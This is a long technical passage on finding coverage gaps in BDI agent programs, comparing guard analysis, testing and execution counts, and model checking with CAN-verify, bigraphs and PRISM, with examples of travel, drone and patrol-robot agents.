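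Specifications can also have gaps that a test on conditions does not address. In *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson describes 26 formal criteria from the mid-1980s for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements. Trials on spacecraft systems at NASA and NASDA, Japan's space agency at the time, supported their usefulness in detecting important information that specifications commonly omit. Engineers have used the criteria as a checklist, and the set has since grown to more than 60.

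### Finding steps missing from a design

An agent's plans may omit something the requirements call for, and comparing guards will not reveal it. *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning* (Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina, 2017) looks for such omissions in Prometheus designs before any code exists. It compares the design with a scenario, which is a required sequence of goals, actions and outside events. At this stage a plan has no guard, only a name, a trigger and the set of goals and actions it produces.

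In the bookseller example, the scenario has the agent receive a purchase request, check the inventory, try to get payment, try again after the first attempt fails, and send the item. In the design, however, the plan for a purchase request produces only the goals of getting payment and sending the item, so nothing checks the inventory. If another programmer later gave the sending plan a guard such as `in_stock`, believing that an earlier step had established it, the missing inventory check would become a coverage gap.

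The design is consistent with the scenario if at least one run of the agent contains all the scenario's steps in the right order, possibly with other steps in between. A step that is itself a goal also counts as met when the agent achieves it through subgoals. Yadav and colleagues give the search for such a run to an ordinary planner, which has three moves available:

- choose a plan for a pending goal;
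- raise one of the goals that an active plan produces;
- mark the current scenario step as done, once its goal is met.

The planner searches for a sequence of moves that reaches the end of the scenario. Any sequence it finds describes a run that fits the scenario. If no such sequence exists, the design and the scenario are inconsistent.

To find the step where the scenario fails, the designer can test longer and longer beginnings of it until one fails. Yadav and colleagues also offer a more direct method, which gives the planner two extra moves, one that skips a scenario step and one that swaps two neighbouring steps. Each has a cost of 100, compared with 1 for an ordinary move, and the planner looks for the solution with the lowest total cost. For the bookseller, it has to skip the inventory check, so the designer can see what is missing. Yadav and colleagues write that any large number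 will do for the cost. However, it must exceed the number of ordinary moves that a skip could save, or the planner may skip a step that the design can reach by a long route.

They compared the planner, Fast Downward, with two model checkers, MCMAS and NuSMV, on 16,088 randomly generated problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each tool finished within ten minutes, for four of the 36 categories.

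| Average size of the design | Fast Downward | MCMAS | NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plans, 3 goals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 57 plans, 42 goals | 87 | 78 | 25 |
| 119 plans, 89 goals | 82 | 34 | 17 |
| 38,943 plans, 19,467 goals | 52 | under 5 | under 5 |

In a medium-difficulty category, the planner averaged 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.3 for MCMAS and 22.3 for NuSMV. Yadav and colleagues explain that the model checkers first build a model of the whole design, whereas the planner's running time depends more on the length of the scenario. The planner also handles designs in which a goal can lead back to itself, by counting the pending instances of each goal.

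A planner suits this comparison because it only has to find one run that follows the scenario. A design therefore passes even if the agent could also take many other runs that ignore it. Since the plans have no guards yet, the run the planner finds may become impossible once programmers add them.

### What the guards leave out

The guard test can prove, without running the program, that the agent will find an applicable plan for an event in every execution. It does so if D includes every belief base the agent could have when it first looks for a plan for the event, and the formula has no solution.

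A solution to the formula is weaker evidence, because the agent may never reach that state. In the fragment where P1 makes B true before raising G2, the solver will report that G2 has no plan when B is false. This is a false alarm if only P1 changes B and its action always works, but a real gap if another task or the outside world can make B false before the agent chooses a plan for G2. The guards are the same in both cases, so checking them alone can't tell the cases apart. An engineer could tell them apart with a D that contained exactly the belief bases in which G2 can arise, but finding those means following the agent's possible steps from the start.

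The test also does not show whether a plan works once the agent has chosen it. Of the seven combinations that the conference agent covers, three rely on the car plan alone, and that plan fails for lack of `car_functional`. A fuller guard would expose this fault, but it would not help the planetary rover, whose two plans already have correct guards and fail only when interleaved. The test misses this failure because the formula for each event is the same whether the rover finishes one task before starting the other or alternates between the two.

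## Why test runs miss uncovered situations

An engineer can also look for gaps by running the agent. A run can settle questions that the guards leave open, such as whether the agent ever reaches a belief base in which no plan applies. But each test follows only one execution, so how much testing can reveal depends heavily on how many executions are possible. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated this number for goal-plan trees of various sizes in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, building on their 2008 discussion paper.

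### Counting the executions

In their model, any action can succeed or fail, for whatever reason. Let S(x) be the number of ways in which x can succeed and F(x) the number of ways in which it can fail, where x is an action, a plan or a goal. For a single action, both are 1. For two steps in sequence,

S(x; y) = S(x) · S(y)

F(x; y) = F(x) + S(x) · F(y)

because the agent attempts y only after x has succeeded. Without failure recovery, a goal succeeds or fails along with the one plan the agent picks, so the counts for its plans are simply added. With recovery, if a goal has j plans with equal counts,

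F(goal) = j! · F(plan)^j

S(goal) = the sum, for i from 1 to j, of j!/(j − i)! · F(plan)^(i−1) · S(plan)

The goal fails only when every plan fails, and the agent can try the j plans in j! orders. Each term of the sum covers the executions in which i − 1 plans fail and the next one succeeds.

The conference agent has few enough possible executions to count by hand. Its car plan has two actions, so it can succeed in one way and fail in two. The flight plan can succeed in one way and fail in four: at the booking, at either action of the boarding subgoal, or on the final trip to the venue.

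| Order of plans | Successful executions | Failed executions |
|---|---|---|
| Car first | 1, plus 2 in which the flight plan rescues the trip | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Flight first | 1, plus 4 in which the car plan rescues the trip | 4 × 2 = 8 |

That makes 24 executions, 8 of them successful. Without failure recovery there would be 8 in all, 2 of them successful.

The figures grow much faster for larger trees. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated them for regular trees, in which every goal has the same number of plans and every plan above the bottom level has the same number of subgoals, with one action before, between and after the subgoals.

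| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Without recovery: succeed / fail | With recovery: succeed / fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 128 / 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² / 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 1.6 million / 6.3 million | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ / 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 1.1 × 10¹² / 6.5 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ / 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ / 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

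At one test a second, running every execution of the smallest tree would take more than 770,000 years. Most of the growth in the number of executions comes from failure recovery, which surprised Winikoff and Cranefield. With recovery, each failed attempt becomes the start of several longer executions, and this happens at every level of the tree.

### Whether real agents have so many

To check the counting rules, Winikoff and Cranefield wrote two small trees in JACK and made the platform run every combination of choices. JACK produced 6 executions for one tree and 162 for the other, as the rules predicted. This confirms the rules, but real programs rarely have such regular trees.

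They therefore also counted the executions of a business-process agent from Daimler, with 57 goals. Its developers had published the shape of the tree but not the contents of the plans. If each plan has one action, the agent has about 1.6 × 10¹² executions with recovery, and if each has four, it has about 1.3 × 10²¹. Both figures are probably too low, since the real plans contain decisions of their own. The developers had specified ten test scenarios and reported that one of the big challenges in testing was finding guards that gave the correct execution in all ten.

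The counts also assume the agent can try plans in any order. Gwendolen tries them in a fixed order, so the factorials drop out of the recurrence if all plans stay applicable. The smallest tree in the table then has about 55 million executions instead of 24 trillion. That is still far more than anyone would test on a physical robot.

The number of possible executions remains large even without runs that have implausibly many failures. For the tree with 363 actions, Winikoff and Cranefield found about 10⁴⁸ executions in which at most a tenth of the attempted actions fail.

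For comparison, they also counted the paths through procedural programs without loops. A program of m statements has the most paths when it is a series of three-way choices, which gives 3^(m/3) paths if m is a multiple of three. With 62 statements the maximum is about 7 billion paths, compared with 24 trillion executions for the agent with 62 actions. Few programs come near the maximum. Across all possible programs of seven statements, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is 4.4.

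### Gaps make the count larger

All these figures assume that every goal always has applicable plans, so they leave out coverage gaps. If the conference agent may also find no applicable plan, either when an event arrives or when it looks for an alternative after a failure, the hand count rises from 24 to 37 executions. In one of the 13 new executions, the car won't start and the budget rules out flying, as in the opening example.

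Winikoff and Cranefield included gaps when they calculated how likely the top goal is to fail. In the tree with 363 actions, if each action fails 1% of the time, the top goal fails in 22% of runs without recovery but in only 0.006% with it. If there is also a 1% chance of finding no applicable plan whenever the agent looks for one, the figure with recovery rises to 1.1%. They consider the effect of such gaps insignificant as long as gaps are rare compared with failing actions. The increase is small in absolute terms, but it is roughly 180-fold, and almost all the remaining failures involve a gap. The top goal's failure rate can't fall below the chance that none of its plans applies at the start, however many plans it has.

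An agent that fails in 0.006% of runs fails about once in 17,000, so random tests mostly repeat the common successes, even though there are more ways to fail than to succeed. Random tests would soon find a gap that occurred in 1% of runs. But the model behind these probabilities treats gaps as random events, whereas a real gap depends on the agent having particular beliefs. If the test conditions never produce those beliefs, more runs under the same conditions won't reveal the gap.

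### One test for every branch

Covering every path is a very strict standard. Winikoff and Cranefield chose it because an agent's past can affect what it does next, so pursuing a goal after a failed plan may differ from pursuing it afresh. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, Winikoff (2016) tried branch coverage, a weaker standard that requires tests to take each branch of the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. For the four trees in the table, the number of tests needed fell to between 78 and 4,767.

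*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) reports higher counts and compares them with the largest number of tests that a procedural program of the same size could need.

| Actions or statements | BDI agent, 2016 | BDI agent, 2017 | Procedural program | Procedural program, 1% exception handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
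| 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

An exception handler is the closest procedural equivalent of failure recovery because it takes over when a statement fails. With a realistic share of handlers, the agent needs more tests in three of the four cases. Switching off failure recovery greatly reduces the number of paths but hardly changes the number of branch tests.

The branch result means that tests can realistically exercise every choice in a fairly large agent at least once, but untested combinations of choices may still fail. Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimum even for ordinary software. The conference agent's car plan can fail because the engine won't start or because the car breaks down on the motorway. Branch coverage requires a test of each failure, and a test in which the flight plan succeeds after the car plan fails, but the flight plan's success can be tested after the engine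 failure alone. The suite can therefore achieve full branch coverage without testing whether the agent can still catch its flight after breaking down on the motorway.

Each test also takes more work than you would expect from the number of tests alone. In the workshop volume *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (Baldoni, Müller and colleagues, 2016), Winikoff explains that a test of an agent includes everything the environment does during the run, as well as the starting conditions. To test the motorway case, someone has to make the car fail halfway and decide which flights are available at that moment.

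### A missing plan has no code to cover

The usual case for measuring code coverage is that tests cannot expose a fault in code they never execute, as Pezzè and Young (2007) explain. A coverage gap can exist even when the tests execute all the code. Consider a delivery robot with two plans:

```
deliver : A & B      <- take_lift
deliver : A & not B  <- take_ramp
```

Here A means that the robot knows where it is, and B means that the lift is working. One test with A and B true and another with A true and B false will run both plans. Each guard is true in one test and false in the other, so even a tool that records both outcomes of every guard will report 100% coverage. But neither test covers the two of the four combinations in which A is false and the robot is lost, and there is no plan for either of them.

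Stricter criteria can reveal this gap. A tool could require tests with A true and with A false, or treat "no guard holds" as a branch that needs its own test. The first criterion works only for beliefs that appear in some guard. The second requires only one test per event, even if the event has many gaps. For the conference agent, testing any one of its nine uncovered belief combinations would count as covering the branch.

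Tests can also miss unhandled cases in ordinary software. *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) describes code that receives one of three results: success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The programmer forgot to handle the recoverable error. Tests of the other two results reach 100% coverage, so a third test that exposes the bug doesn't raise the figure. An engineer who deleted tests that didn't raise coverage would delete that third test.

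Such omissions may be common. Cook quotes Robert Glass, who attributed about 35% of software defects to missing logic paths and another 40% to unique combinations of paths. Tests with full branch coverage can miss both kinds. The figures are rough and concern software in general, so they don't establish how often plan libraries have gaps.

Testers can find some omissions by starting from the requirements instead of the code. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, did this for a bushfire simulation and found requirements that the program did not meet. If the requirements cover the case of a lost robot, someone will write a test for it. But requirements can also omit situations. Marick (2000), in *Faults of Omission*, distinguishes omissions made in coding, in design and in the requirements.

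Even when a test reaches a gap, the tester needs to know the right outcome to recognize it, because a dropped event may look like a normal ending. Sometimes giving up is correct, as in Winikoff and Cranefield's example of a traffic agent that cannot route cars across a bridge blocked by an accident. An agent may also achieve its goal while behaving badly, for example by turning every light at a junction green.

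### What tests do better

Tests have an advantage over any analysis of the program because they can use the real machine. A test in a real corridor may reveal that the robot's laser fails to detect a glass door, so the robot treats its path as clear. It may also show that the lift takes two minutes when the plan allows one, or that the interpreter has a bug. A model checker that runs the agent's code might catch the interpreter bug, but it still needs a description of the corridor and the lift. If whoever wrote that description didn't know about the glass door, the model checker won't find the problem.

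Tests are also easy to repeat after a change. The Daimler developers could run their process models directly and reported finding and correcting errors quickly. Winikoff and Cranefield accept that this is useful but point out that it is not evidence that testing alone is enough.

### Merging paths that reach the same state

The path counts are a problem for exhaustive search too, since no program could finish following 10¹⁰⁷ executions one by one. A model checker avoids much of this work by storing the states it has visited. When another path reaches a stored state, the checker stops following that path, because what the agent can do next depends only on its current state. A tester can rarely do this with a physical robot, which usually has to start each run from the beginning.

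Merging can greatly reduce the number of states to explore during failure recovery. If ten plans for an event fail one after another, the agent can have tried them in 3,628,800 orders. But if the failed attempts leave no trace in its beliefs, only the set of remaining plans matters afterwards, and there are just 1,024 possible sets. This reduction is lost if each attempt leaves a different lasting belief, such as a record of when it failed.

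Merging identical states also helps with concurrent tasks, which Winikoff and Cranefield left out of their main counts. An agent can interleave two tasks of ten steps each in 184,756 ways. But each task can be at only 11 points, from not started to finished, so if the order of the steps doesn't affect the agent's beliefs, the search has only 11 × 11 = 121 states to visit. With ten such tasks, there are 11¹⁰ states, or about 26 billion. Merging does not remove this exponential growth in the number of states, which is called state explosion.

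## Exploring every execution of an agent program

By merging identical states, a search can cover every execution of an agent program without running the executions one at a time. Each state records the agent's pending events, belief base and intentions. The search works like this:

```
store the starting state and put it on the to-do list
while the to-do list is not empty:
    take a state s from the list
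    for every rule that fits s, and every way to apply it:
        work out the resulting state t; draw an arrow from s to t
        if t is not stored yet:
            store t, note that it came from s, put it on the list
for every arrow that removes an intention:
    label the state before the removal
        "success" if the intention had nothing left to do
        "failure" if it still had steps to take
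```

The label goes on the state before the removal because CAN removes both finished and stuck intentions, and the two cases can look the same afterwards. An engineer can reconstruct a failure by starting at a state labelled "failure" and following the notes back to the beginning. If the search takes states from the list in the order it added them, the reconstructed path is a shortest path to that failure.

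Each intention includes the plans the agent is holding in reserve, so two states with the same beliefs but different reserve plans are distinct. The fuller conference agent, for example, has two possible executions. In one, it tries the car plan, which fails immediately, and then flies. In the other, it flies first and keeps the car plan in reserve. The two paths merge only when the agent reaches the venue and drops the car plan.

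The search ends if the number of states is finite. A finite list of true-or-false beliefs gives finitely many belief bases, and without recursive plans an intention can't grow forever. An execution may still be endless even when the number of states is finite. Archibald and colleagues (2022) describe a surveillance drone with a patrol goal whose success and failure conditions are both permanently false, so the drone never stops pursuing it. Because its situations recur, the graph has only 239 states, and the endless patrol appears as a loop.

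### Waiting events and stuck intentions

An event with no applicable plan may simply have come up too early. Suppose the conference agent has no car and no budget, knows of a flight, and has a second event to handle:

```
travel   : budget_allowed & flight_available  <- book_flight; get_onboard; go_to_venue
expenses : true                               <- file_claim      (adds budget_allowed)
```

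While `travel` is a pending event, the agent hasn't looked for a plan, so nothing has failed. Once the agent adopts it, the guard is false, so the intention can't take a step. The rules now allow the agent to remove the intention, but they also allow it to file the claim first, which would make the flight plan applicable. Whether the agent gets to the conference depends on the order in which it handles the two events.

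An engineer can use the finished graph to tell a temporary block from a permanent gap. Starting at the state where the intention is blocked, they ignore every arrow that removes it and look for a later state in which it can take a step. If such a state exists, the block is temporary, and reordering the work may be enough. Otherwise, the intention can never progress, and either the library needs another plan or an earlier step has to change. When the agent has only one intention and nothing outside changes its beliefs, a fully blocked intention can never progress, because the agent has no step left that could change those beliefs.

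Published definitions of CAN differ on how long an agent can wait after a plan fails. Archibald and colleagues compare two versions of the recovery rule. In one, the agent discards the failed plan in one step and looks for an alternative in a later step, so another task may change its beliefs in between. In the other, it discards the plan and starts on the alternative in a single step, so no such change can happen. A search based on one version can therefore report a failure that the other would avoid. Archibald and colleagues consider it unclear which version is better in practice.

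### From program text to a graph

CAN-verify, the tool by Xu and colleagues, automates the whole process for CAN programs. It first runs static checks, which don't require executing the program, to find syntax errors, undefined actions, plans used where a belief should be, and events with no relevant plan. It can also warn when an event has fewer plans than a minimum set by the programmer. A minimum of two would flag `travel` in the short travel program, where the agent has no other plan if the car plan fails.

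The tool then translates the program into a bigraph. *Practical Modelling with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and Sevegnani, 2024) describes bigraphs as a graphical way to model where things are and how they connect, with rewrite rules for how the system changes. Things can sit inside other things, and links can join things in different places. The agent model has separate regions for beliefs, pending events, intentions and the plan library. The belief base contains a token for each belief, each plan contains its guard and body, and a link joins each event to its relevant plans.

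A rewrite rule has a left pattern and a right pattern, and can replace any occurrence of the left pattern in the bigraph with the right one. For instance, a rule handles an event by replacing the event's token with a copy of the plans linked to it.

Failure takes more work to model. CAN's recovery rule applies when a plan has no possible step, but a program can find that out only by trying. The 2022 model therefore uses markers. When the conference agent tries to start a car that it doesn't believe to be functional, the rewriting goes as follows:

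1. A rule puts a "take a step" marker on the intention.
2. Further rules move the marker down through the chosen plan to `start_car`.
3. The model compares the action's precondition with the belief base and doesn't find `car_functional`.
4. A failure marker replaces the action and moves up to the nearest point where the agent has plans in reserve.
5. The model deletes the failed plan and tests the guard of the flight plan.

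Belief checks and updates have priority over all other rules, so the agent never acts on a half-updated belief base. Archibald and colleagues prove that every step in the CAN rules has a matching finite series of rewrites.

BigraphER, a program that applies rewrite rules, explores all the reachable states. It labels each state by matching patterns, such as an empty set of intentions, and writes out the graph of states. The model checker PRISM then tests properties of that graph. Xu and colleagues chose PRISM because BigraphER already writes its file format, but any model checker that can import a ready-made graph would work.

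### What the verdicts mean

CAN-verify always checks four properties. The one for guaranteed success is

A [ F ("no_failure" & X ("empty_intention")) ]

where X means "in the next state". On every path, the agent must at some point complete its intention without failure and have no intentions left one step later. The second property replaces A with E, which asks whether at least one execution succeeds. The other two ask the same about failure. For an agent with a single event, the four answers can be read together:

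| Success on all paths | Success on some path | Failure on all paths | Failure on some path | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | Every execution succeeds |
| no | yes | no | yes | Some executions succeed and some fail |
| no | no | yes | yes | Every execution fails |
| no | yes | no | no | Some succeed and the rest never end |
| no | no | no | yes | Some fail and the rest never end |
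| no | no | no | no | No execution ends |

Without recursive plans, the results in the last three rows can occur only if the agent keeps retrying a goal. Such a goal can also hide an endless execution in the second row. A programmer who checked only the two failure properties would miss the loop in the last row, even though the agent never achieves its goal.

None of the four properties mentions guards or plans. The tool reports that an event can fail, and the programmer has to infer whether the cause was a missing plan, a false precondition or a conflict between tasks.

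"Success" also means only that the agent completed a plan. Archibald and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a drone that has to retrieve an object. Three of its plans use different routes and require both the engine and the sensors to work. A fourth returns the drone to base after a sensor fault, and a fifth parks it and sends its position after an engine fault. The guards cover every combination of faults, and the model checker confirms that the event always ends in success, but this counts a drone that returns to base without the object as successful.

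Programmers can check for the outcome they want by adding a property about beliefs, written as a sentence such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds". The tool translates the sentence into a formula, so it must match a template exactly. If the sentence lists several beliefs, they must all hold in the same state. A robot that inspects one floor, forgets the result and then inspects another would therefore not satisfy a property that requires both results.

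### The travel program from eight starting points

CAN-verify can repeat its analysis for several initial belief bases if the programmer lists them in the program file. The short travel program is small enough to analyse by hand in the same way. The following calculation, which Xu and colleagues did not publish, applies the CAN rules to all eight combinations of `own_car`, `driving_distance` and `car_functional`. In every case the agent starts at home with the beliefs `engine_off` and `not_at_venue`. If it started at the venue, the property "eventually at_venue" would hold before the agent did anything.

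| Beliefs at the start | Combinations | What happens | States in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `own_car` or `driving_distance` missing | 6 | The agent finds no applicable plan | 4 | failure |
| Both present, `car_functional` missing | 1 | The agent chooses the plan but can't start the car | 5 | failure |
| All three present | 1 | The agent starts the car and drives to the venue | 8 | success |

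The guard holds in two of the eight combinations, which matches the 25% coverage calculated from the guards alone. The trip succeeds in only one of the eight, or 12.5%. When the agent owns a car within driving distance of the venue but doesn't believe the car works, the guard holds but the trip fails.

All seven failing cases give the same four verdicts. Properties about beliefs don't distinguish them either, because the agent never acts and its beliefs never change. However, the programmer can compare the starting beliefs. Removing any one of the three beliefs from the successful case makes the trip fail, so the agent needs all three, but the guard tests only two.

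The number of starting points doubles with each belief the programmer wants to vary. Ten beliefs would require 1,024 runs of the tool, so for larger programs it makes sense to find uncovered combinations with a solver first, then explore executions from some of them.

### Two tasks that block each other

The search is more useful when tasks run side by side, since the order of their steps can create a fault that neither task has alone. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that analyses dust and takes photographs after a volcanic eruption:

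```
sensing : true                     <- dust || photo
dust    : ram_free & storage_free  <- collect_dust; analyse; send_back
photo   : ram_free & storage_free  <- focus_camera; save_shots; zip_shots
```

The drone starts with its memory (`ram_free`) and storage (`storage_free`) both free. Its actions use them as follows:

| Task | Action | Precondition | Change to beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | `collect_dust` | memory free | memory no longer free |
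| Dust | `analyse` | none | none |
| Dust | `send_back` | storage free | memory and storage free |
| Photo | `focus_camera` | none | none |
| Photo | `save_shots` | storage free | storage no longer free |
| Photo | `zip_shots` | memory free | memory and storage free |

The model checker reports that `sensing` can fail, although the static checks find no problem. The backwards calculation gives the same two guards, since each task on its own needs free memory and free storage.

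One failing execution begins with the drone choosing both plans while memory and storage are free. It collects dust, which takes up the memory. Then it focuses the camera and saves the photographs, which takes up the storage. It can still analyse the dust, but it can't send the results until storage is free, and it can't compress the photographs until memory is free. Each task needs the resource the other holds, and neither has an alternative plan, so the mission fails. Both beliefs remain false afterwards, so if the drone received a second `sensing` request, neither `dust` nor `photo` would have an applicable plan.

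Each task has four steps, counting the choice of a plan as one. If a blocked task may wait while the other continues, a hand count gives 29 possible executions. More than half of them, 15, end in the deadlock, and the other 14 complete both tasks. Four steps give each task five positions, so the two tasks have 5 × 5 = 25 combined positions. These determine what is free, so the search can cover all 29 executions by visiting only 25 states.

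CAN's rules let two concurrent tasks advance as long as either can take a step, but in the 2022 bigraph model, the whole intention fails as soon as an attempt to advance one task is blocked. Suppose the drone has collected dust but hasn't yet chosen its photo plan. While the memory is in use, `photo` has no applicable plan. Under CAN's rules, it can wait until the drone sends back the dust results, which frees the memory and storage. In the model, trying `photo` before then ends the mission.

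Archibald and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out such extra failures, because it guarantees a matching series of rewrites for each CAN step but not the reverse. The deadlock is a failure under both sets of rules, so the overall result for this drone is the same. In another concurrent program, a reported failure might disappear if the rules allowed the agent to wait, so an engineer should check the failing path before adding a plan.

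Xu and colleagues suggest that the conflict between the tasks may explain the fault, and propose testing this by replacing `dust || photo` with `dust; photo`. The drone then finishes the dust task before it starts the photo task, and the model checker finds that every execution succeeds. The change removes the fault, but it permits only one of the 14 safe orders. For example, the drone can no longer focus its camera while it analyses dust, although that would be safe.

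The drone could also receive `dust` and `photo` as two separate events, each with its own intention. Archibald and colleagues built that graph too but couldn't check whether a given task succeeded, because intentions in CAN have no names. When one of several intentions disappears, the state doesn't show which one it was. In their 2025 paper, they number each intention after its top-level plan, assuming that the agent handles only one instance of an event at a time.

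### A patrol robot and the cost of more floors

Xu and colleagues' other main example is a robot that cleans and inspects a building. These are its plans for the ground floor of a two-storey version:

| Event | Guard | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| `patrol` | always true | Repeats `check` until it believes that both floors are inspected |
| `check` | `at_F1` | Repeats `vacuum` until `F1_clean` holds, then repeats `inspect` until `F1_inspected` holds, then goes upstairs |
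| `vacuum` | `at_F1` and `F1_dirty` | Cleans the floor |
| `inspect` | `at_F1` and `F1_uninspected` | Inspects the floor |

Each repetition is a declarative goal with the failure condition `false`, so the robot never gives up on it.

The upper floor has matching plans, except that the last step of `check` there takes the robot back down. The robot starts on the ground floor, which is dirty and uninspected, while the upper floor is already clean and inspected. The tool finds that `patrol` always succeeds, and that it also does when the robot starts upstairs.

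Both starting points specify whether each floor is clean or dirty. If a programmer left out `F1_dirty`, the robot would have no applicable plan for `vacuum` on the ground floor. It wouldn't believe `F1_clean` either, and the failure condition is `false`, so it would retry `vacuum` forever. All four built-in properties would be false. The successful result therefore covers only the starting beliefs that the programmer listed.

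Xu and colleagues tested how the analysis scales by increasing the number of floors to 20. The time needed to build the graph grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. If the trend continued, 30 floors would take roughly a week. The researchers don't consider this a problem in practice because programmers use the tool at design time. That is reasonable for a final check, but two hours per run would seriously hinder a programmer who wants to test every edit or compare eight starting points.

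It isn't clear how much of this growth comes from the robot itself. The robot handles one event, and its guards normally leave it only one applicable plan at a time, so under the CAN rules the number of steps should grow much more slowly than the running time. Xu and colleagues plot time but not states. Some of the cost probably comes from the bigraph model, which represents each step as several rewrites and has to search for matching patterns each time. The four drone programs in the 2022 paper also suggest that the number of states is only part of the cost:

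| Program | States | Transitions | Time to build the graph | Time to check the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless patrol | 239 | 287 | 7.30 s | 0.081 s |
| Dust and photos, one intention | 731 | 879 | 20.47 s | 0.01 s |
| Dust and photos, two intentions | 856 | 1,074 | 15.11 s | not checked |
| Retrieving an object | 644 | 922 | 79.98 s | 0.002 s |

The retrieval drone has fewer states than the dust-and-photo drone but takes about four times as long to build. Archibald and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of items in its bigraph, which includes the whole plan library. They also count the small rewrites inside each agent step as states, which helps explain why the dust-and-photo drone has 731 states although its two tasks have only 25 combined positions. A type of rule whose intermediate results don't appear in the graph could hide those states. Faster pattern matching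 would also reduce build times, and they report that a newer solver made matching more than 100 times faster on various other bigraph models.

In another example from their 2025 paper, the program itself causes the state explosion. A drone photographs patches of wetland after a storm and reports whether each is flooded. The photograph and the report each have two possible outcomes, so there are four combinations for each patch and 4ⁿ for n patches, or over a million for ten. As Archibald and colleagues added patches, the number of states grew exponentially, and the time to build the graph again rose from seconds to hours. Checking the finished graph always took less than 0.01 seconds. Building the graph therefore takes nearly all the time, and once it exists an engineer can check many properties with little extra computation.

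### Limits of the model

CAN-verify handles only propositional beliefs, which are fixed statements with no variables or numbers. The programmer has to replace a guard such as `distance(From, To) > 500` with a belief like `long_trip` and make sure it is true for the right trips. The search could then not find a gap at exactly 500 km. Programs also become longer, since the patrol robot needs new plans for every floor, while a language with variables could use one plan for all of them.

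The 2022 model represents `b` and `not b` by two different tokens, and a guard holds only if its token is in the belief base. A belief base can therefore contain neither token, and then the guards `b` and `not b` don't cover every situation. A calculation that treats each belief as simply true or false would miss this gap. A programmer can avoid it by starting with one token from each pair and having every action that adds one delete the other.

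The ban on recursive plans rules out a natural way to write a repeated task, so the patrol robot repeats its checks through a persistent goal. That works for retrying until a condition holds, but a programmer with an existing recursive library would have to rewrite it before using the tool, and might introduce or remove a coverage gap.

The tool also records the effects of actions without carrying them out. In the basic version, starting a functional car always leaves the agent believing that the engine is on, and beliefs change only through the agent's own actions. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues add external changes during a run, and in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, they add probabilities.

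The search explores every execution the CAN language allows, so it can report a failure that an interpreter with a fixed plan order would never reach. The report is still useful because the failure could appear if someone reordered the plans or moved the program to another interpreter. Missing a real failure is more dangerous. The deployed drone can fail even though every path in the model succeeds, for example if a bug in the interpreter drops an event or the code that controls the camera never frees the storage.

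## Letting sensor readings and the world vary during the search

A search can find a gap only if its model of the agent's surroundings can produce the beliefs that expose the gap. For example, the conference agent has no plan for boarding if the airline cancels its booking. Running the basic CAN search from all sixteen combinations of the beliefs in the agent's two upper guards would not reveal this gap. Booking makes `flight_booked` true, and the agent does nothing else before it looks for a boarding plan, so the belief can't become false before then.

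The search can reach this gap only if something other than the agent can change the agent's beliefs. The table compares three ways of modelling the environment.

| Environment model | What can change during a run | Cancelled booking | False alarms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several starting belief bases | Only what the agent's own actions change | Missed | Starting points that can't occur |
| Listed outside changes | Whatever the engineer lists, before any step | Found if cancellation is on the list | Listed changes that can't occur |
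| Arbitrary readings | Every sensor reading, each time the agent acts | Found if the agent reads its booking status | Readings that can't occur together or in that order |

### A drone in changeable weather

Archibald and colleagues add outside changes to CAN in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2022). An environment state is a set of current facts about the world, plus any newly requested events. The engineer writes a transition function δ, which gives every state that may follow a given one. If the weather is calm and the drone has detected nothing, for instance, δ allows four successors: no change, a storm, a detection, or both at once. Each reasoning cycle then has three parts:

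1. The environment moves to one of the states that δ allows.
2. The agent replaces its belief base with the new environment state.
3. The agent takes one step, such as choosing a plan or performing an action.

Actions now change the environment instead of the belief base. The agent learns the result when it next perceives the environment, and by then someone else may have undone the change.

The bigraph model represents the whole cycle, including δ, and hides many of the small rewrites that made the earlier drone models larger. BigraphER and PRISM process it as before.

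The example is a drone that looks for an object and returns to base once it has found one. Lightly simplified, its plans are:

```
patrol_init : true                        <- goal(detection, patrol_task, false); return
patrol_task : true                        <- goal(harsh_weather, patrol, false); pause
patrol      : true                        <- fly_patrol
pause       : harsh_weather & not parked  <- activate_parking; wait
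pause       : harsh_weather & parked      <- wait
```

Each `goal` lists its success condition first and its failure condition last. The drone patrols until it detects an object, pausing when the weather turns harsh and then starting again. In the model, an object or a storm may appear at any step, and a storm ends only after the drone has waited.

The drone should never return to base in harsh weather. In the notation of the model checker, this is

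¬E [ F (harsh_weather ∧ ¬returned ∧ X X returned) ]

The property has two X's because the drone acts in one step and perceives the effect in the next. PRISM found that the property was false and located the violating states, which revealed two flaws. If the drone has detected an object, the outer goal can succeed while the drone is still parking, so the drone stops parking and flies home through the storm. A storm can also begin just after a detection, and the plan doesn't check the weather before `return`.

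Archibald and colleagues fixed the first flaw by adding `not harsh_weather` to the success condition of the patrol goal. For the second, they replaced the bare `return` with a goal that pauses in harsh weather, as the patrol does.

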